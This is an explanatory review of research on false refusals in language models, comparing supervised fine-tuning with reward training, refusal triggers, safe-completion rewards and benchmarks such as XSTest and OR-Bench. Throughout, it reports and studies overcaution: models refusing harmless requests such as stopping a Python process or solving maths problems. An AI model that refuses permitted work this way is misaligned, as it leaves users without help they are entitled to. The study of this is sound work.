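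The researchers would ask every copy for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, before and after training. They would then tell each copy that a miss was only 4 times as bad and check whether it stopped sending patients with a 10% risk to hospital. If the reward-trained copy still put those patients at 10% but changed its decisions, its caution would lie in an adjustable threshold. If it put them at 60% and kept sending them to hospital, reward training would have distorted its judgement. If it put them at 10% and still sent them to hospital, its estimates would be sound, but it would have learned a referral habit that new instructions couldn't easily change.

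Developers could reward a third copy for accurate probabilities as well as good decisions, as Che and colleagues propose. If its estimates stayed accurate while those of the copy rewarded only for decisions became inflated, developers could prevent the inflation by rewarding accurate estimates too.

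## Whether supervised fine-tuning or reward training causes more false refusals

The proposed experiment with invented patients would compare the two kinds of training directly. The closest existing work tests chatbots on requests they should or shouldn't refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A chatbot that declines because the question mentions killing has made a false refusal. Researchers have measured false refusals more often than any other false alarm in language models.

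### How researchers measure false refusals

XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, written by people. OR-Bench has 80,000, written by language models. The models wrote harmful prompts and turned them into harmless ones that still sounded toxic, and OR-Bench kept those that other models seemed likely to refuse. A subset of about 1,000, OR-Bench-Hard, contains prompts that models refused especially often. Both tests also include actually harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

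Some researchers count refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Others have a second language model read each reply. This also catches replies that lecture the user about safety instead of answering the question, without explicitly refusing.

Developers have recently reported low rates of false refusals. *Section 8*, an independent summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a refusal rate of 0.04% on harmless requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rate of false refusals as among the lowest of any recent model.

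Newer models don't always refuse fewer harmless requests. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and the older Opus 4.1 only 0.13%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic said that the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5.1 would keep blocking some harmless uses because the model had become better at hacking and the company wanted a wider safety margin. These classifiers are separate from the model, so retraining the model would not remove their false alarms.

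Research papers report much higher rates, probably because they use harder prompts. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested one group of models on several sets of prompts. On average, the models refused 6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, 12% in XSTest and 40% in FalseReject, the researchers' own set. They had kept only prompts that at least one model refused, which pushes the rate up. Such a test is useful for comparing training methods but a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet false refusals.

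### How refusals spread during supervised fine-tuning

Developers who use supervised fine-tuning for safety add harmful prompts with example refusals to ordinary training data. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused 75%. But the training also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sounded harmful to more than 20%.

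Lu and colleagues explain this by the effect that training on one prompt has on another. If training makes refusal more likely for a prompt x, the effect on a different prompt x′ is roughly

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much the model's answers to the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. When K is high, an adjustment that makes the model refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

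The researchers tracked K between harmful prompts, harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and ordinary prompts. K stayed high between the first two groups throughout training, so the model kept treating them as similar while it learned to refuse. The probability of refusing even to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% for a while. To fix this, Lu and colleagues first trained the models to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless prompts that sounded harmful, then taught them to refuse. They report fewer false refusals with little loss of safety.

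This explanation also applies to reward training, which adjusts the same parameters as supervised fine-tuning. Rewarding a model for refusing harmful prompts should also make it more likely to refuse similar prompts.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the wording in harmful prompts that leads models to refuse harmless requests too. One of their harmful prompts asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the example answer refuses the whole request. The model may therefore learn to associate refusal with "create a video", or even with "Can you help me". Xue and colleagues call this harmless wording a refusal trigger.

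To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep those events without the harmful intent. For instance, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They repeated the extraction if GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new prompt. They also had GPT-4o write looser versions of each trigger, which kept fewer and fewer of its details.

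The next table shows how often an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused these prompts. This model refuses few requests of any kind before safety training. In the last column, training weighted refusals at 0.2 and helpful answers to ordinary prompts at 0.8.

| Harmless test prompt | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
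| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained on refusals alone refused almost everything, so the last column is more informative. Refusals became less common as the prompts shared less with the harmful training prompts, which fits the idea that shared wording causes them. But the looser prompts may also just sound safer. In a similar test by Xue and colleagues, Llama 2 refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the loosest versions even before the new training.

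They also measured how similarly Llama 2 represents ordinary requests and the triggers. At each layer, the model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and averaged it over the layers from the fifteenth onwards. For each request, they then averaged its similarity to the closest 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers. Requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than requests it answered.

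This closeness doesn't prove that the triggers cause refusals, but retraining gives better evidence. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions in Llama 3's safety training with 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers, each with a helpful answer. False refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 99.9% to 59%, though they had been only 17% before any safety training. On school maths problems, they fell from 96% to 1%. However, a model that refuses 96% of maths problems is easy to improve. Lu and colleagues used about as many ordinary instructions and report that their models kept their general abilities.

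### What the example answers teach

Developers can also reduce false refusals by changing what the example answers say. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow. They fine-tuned several models on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, but varied the answers. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after fine-tuning. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and MaliciousInstruct contains harmful ones.

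| Example answers to harmful prompts | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 72% | 5% |

The researchers asked both models how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on statements and reasons responded with an apology and a refusal to explain anything that might cause harm, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When the researchers asked the second model how to blow up a house, it answered that this was illegal and dangerous.

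Kim and Kim conclude that the stock refusal statement teaches models to react to superficial cues. Its wording is the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a prompt looks vaguely similar. A reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is specific to the request, and no comparable reason applies to a harmless prompt about a balloon. Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 60%. This suggests that much of the false refusal problem comes from learning to open with a refusal.

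After the change, Llama answered 6% of MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests instead of 2%, and another model, Mistral, answered 6% instead of none. But on four tests of how well the models resisted attempts to trick them, training on reasons alone did about as well as training on statements and reasons. Since the prompts and the training method stayed the same, the example answers alone must have caused the differences in false refusals.

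Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to try to reduce false refusals. To build their dataset, FalseReject, they used one language model to write harmless prompts that sounded harmful and a second to check whether the prompts were really unsafe. The first model then revised its prompts using the second's feedback. After further checks, the dataset had about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 human-reviewed test prompts. The example answers explain how a request could be harmless or harmful, help with the harmless reading, and warn about the harmful one.

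Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 FalseReject examples to 12,000 ordinary ones and trained Llama-3-8B on the mixture. On OR-Bench-Hard, the share of harmless prompts with a useful answer rose from 45% to 65%. On FalseReject's own test it rose from 57% to 99%, but they had made those prompts the same way as the training prompts. Safety improved slightly on three of the four test sets of harmful prompts, and the model already had a perfect score on the fourth.

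The scoring may exaggerate how well the trained models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both kinds of prompt, so a model could score 100% by giving everyone some general help and a warning. The examples teach a similar style. Still, a user with a harmless question would usually prefer such an answer to an outright refusal.

### How the reward changes the best policy

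Reward training can also make a model refuse too much. If developers train it only on harmful prompts and score only safety, it earns the maximum reward by refusing everything.

Other policies can earn just as much reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replying "Cocktails are sweet" to a question about making a Molotov cocktail. But in the paper's early training runs, the reward soon stopped rising, replies became much shorter, and the model ended up refusing harmless requests too.

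The threshold formula, F/(F + M), shows how a broader reward changes the best policy. F is the reward a model loses by refusing a harmless prompt, and M is the reward it loses by answering a harmful one. Under a reward for safety alone, F is zero, so the threshold is zero. Suppose the developers add harmless prompts on which a helpful answer scores 0.8 and a refusal scores 0.2. F is then 0.6. If answering a harmful prompt scores 0.1 and refusing it scores 1, M is 0.9, and the threshold rises to 40%.

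Kim and colleagues made this kind of change in their method, TARS, which trains a model to reason before it answers. A moderation program scores the safety of replies to harmful prompts, and a reward model scores the helpfulness of replies to harmless ones. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and some of the easier OR-Bench prompts. Adding the OR-Bench prompts reduced false refusals without making the model less safe.

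TARS uses GRPO, which largely cancels the difference in size between F and M, so the threshold for refusing should be close to 50%. The mix of training prompts still affects what the model learns, because it changes how likely a prompt with a given phrase is to be harmful. Suppose a phrase is nine times as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones. If half the training prompts are harmful, a prompt with this phrase has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the model does best to answer. If nine in ten are harmful, the chance is 50%, and refusing is as good as answering.

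Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in the training data from 10% to 90%. Models trained on a larger share were safer but refused more harmless requests. Ordinary users ask for harmful things much less than half the time, so an even mixture would overstate how common harm is. This could make a model over-cautious even if its designers had correctly weighted false refusals against harmful answers.

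### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

OpenAI changed the options as well as the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training method that the company used for GPT-5. Its reward for each reply is

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative, so even a refusal can score high on helpfulness if it includes a reason and suggests something better.

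The researchers' example is a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused outright when slightly different wording made the purpose sound suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the technical details, recommended the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for a supplier. Three possible replies might receive the following rewards (the scores are invented).

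| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A full answer to a plainly harmless question would have a safety score of 1 and earn 0.9, while a full answer that broke the rules would earn nothing. A full answer therefore earns more on average than a bare refusal unless the chance of a violation is above 89%, but it earns more than general guidance only if that chance is below 33%. Multiplying the scores does little to make a model choose a bare refusal over a risky answer. The reward encourages safety mainly because a limited answer can earn more than a risky one.

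Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to either answer or refuse and the other trained to use safe completion. Outside reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts, some of them harmless, about illegal activities and other wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and called the rest ties.

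These figures don't show how many false refusals the method prevented. On a larger set of prompts, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where refusing had not been a false alarm. It rose by a small but clear amount on harmless and ambiguous requests. On 620 biology prompts, including harmless ones that sounded dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale and safety stayed about the same.

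Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning and then reward training. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers, which showed how to help partially. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the combined method, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the examples, or show which kind of training causes more false refusals.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

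*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reward training on the same set of prompts, STAR-1. The supervised models learned from example reasoning and answers, while the reward-trained models wrote their own, which a reward model scored. Higher figures in the table mean safer replies.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 |
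| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reward | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reward training scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on both tests, but Jia and colleagues didn't measure false refusals. An AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. The reward-trained models may have judged requests better or just refused more of them. They did as well at maths as before training or slightly better, so they weren't refusing everything, but they may still have refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

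Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the next word was at points in the reasoning where models write words such as "wait" or "but". On harmful prompts, the uncertainty fell from 0.24 in the original DeepSeek model to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.09 after reward training. A model that settles on a refusal this quickly might also overlook the harmless reading of an ambiguous request. They took this measurement only on harmful prompts and maths problems, so they didn't test this possibility.

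Kim and colleagues measured false refusals after training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method, using the same prompts and about the same amount of computing. TARS, which combines reward training with reasoning, achieved the best balance between resisting attacks and answering XSTest's harmless prompts. Reward training without reasoning came second, ahead of supervised fine-tuning with reasoning. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the supervised models.

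The difference in safety was large in some tests. In one attack, a second model keeps rewording a harmful request until it gets an answer. When the models finished their reasoning properly, TARS resisted this attack 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the supervised model. However, supervised fine-tuning with reasoning was safer than reward training without reasoning against an attack that adds a specially computed string of characters to a prompt.

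The supervised model imitated replies from DeepSeek-R1, while TARS received scores for safety and helpfulness, so TARS's advantage may come from those scores and not from reward training itself. This explanation is less likely because another method that used the same scores also did worse than TARS. That method ranked eight replies per prompt by score and trained on the better and worse ones.

Supervised fine-tuning did not always increase false refusals. Before comparing the methods, Kim and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about harmful prompts. The model then refused fewer harmless requests, but later reward training reversed part of this improvement while making the model safer.

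Xue and colleagues provide the closest comparison that reports false-refusal rates for both methods. They trained the uncensored Llama 3 model by supervised fine-tuning and, separately, by reward training with a rule-based check on whether a reply was harmful. Both methods used the same harmful prompts, and the harmless data was either ordinary instructions or the trigger-based prompts. The averages below are calculated from the paper's individual results because its reported overall average for the untrained model is 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

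| Training | Harmless data | Harmless requests refused, five tests | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmful requests answered, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | 16.8% | 83.4% |
| Supervised | Ordinary instructions | 89.6% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Reward | Ordinary instructions | 34.9% | 98.5% | 2.8% |
| Supervised | Trigger-based prompts | 28.5% | 59.2% | 4.4% |
| Reward | Trigger-based prompts | 16.2% | 57.1% | 13.3% |

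Reward training led to fewer false refusals than supervised fine-tuning with either kind of harmless data. But on OR-Bench-Hard, where every prompt sounds harmful, the two methods differed by only one or two percentage points, while changing the harmless data lowered the false refusal rate by about 40 points for both. With ordinary instructions as the harmless data, the large gap between the methods comes mostly from tests such as school maths, which only the supervised model refused.

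The reward-trained models also answered more harmful requests, so they may simply have had a higher threshold for refusing. With the trigger-based prompts, reward training avoided about 12 false refusals per 100 harmless requests but led to about 9 more answers per 100 harmful ones. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, this tradeoff would be worthwhile only if answering a harmful request were less than 1.4 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If one request in 100 were harmful, it would be worthwhile as long as answering a harmful request were less than about 136 times as bad.

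The scoring might also understate false refusals by reward-trained models. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which supervised fine-tuning teaches directly. If a reward-trained model sometimes declined in other words, the search would count those replies as answers. That would lower its measured false-refusal rate and raise its measured miss rate, which is the pattern in the table.

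The evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning on example refusals causes more false refusals than reward training that gives credit for helping with harmless requests. The clinical agents fit this pattern, since they checked harmless cases too much after supervised training and asked fewer questions after reward training. But the difference is uncertain for prompts that sound harmful, where the choice of harmless training data matters more than the method. A reward for safety alone can make a model refuse nearly everything. Reward training may also fail to correct refusals that earlier training has made almost universal, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of identical refusals.

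Lu and colleagues' equation suggests one reason why supervised fine-tuning might spread refusals to similar prompts more than reward training does. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards the exact words of an example refusal even after the model has learned to refuse the prompt, whereas reward training mostly stops changing the model once all its replies to a harmful prompt score equally well. None of these studies tested whether this difference affects how far refusals spread.

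### A matched experiment

A fair test would train two copies of a model that rarely refuses, such as the uncensored Llama, on the same prompts. Researchers could have the original model write several replies to each prompt, score them for safety and helpfulness, and use supervised fine-tuning to train one copy on the best replies. The other copy would write its own replies during training and receive rewards from the same scoring system. If the original model almost never refused harmful prompts, the researchers would have to add some good refusals to both copies' training.

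They would repeat the comparison with two kinds of harmless data, ordinary instructions and prompts that only sound harmful. For each method, they would adjust the share of harmful prompts until the model refused, say, 95% of harmful requests it hadn't seen before. Otherwise, one method could produce fewer false refusals simply because it let more harmful requests through. A second model would check the replies to catch refusals with unusual wording.

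XSTest's 250 harmless prompts would be too few alone. If one model refused 20% of them and the other 25%, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be a little under 2 points. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times, because two runs of the same method can differ.

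If the supervised models refused more harmless prompts with both kinds of harmless data, supervised fine-tuning itself would be the cause. If the gap appeared only with ordinary instructions, supervised fine-tuning would be worse at learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using unrelated examples, and developers could fix that by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If there were no gap, the differences in earlier studies probably came from the example answers, the rewards or the share of harmful requests that each model let through.
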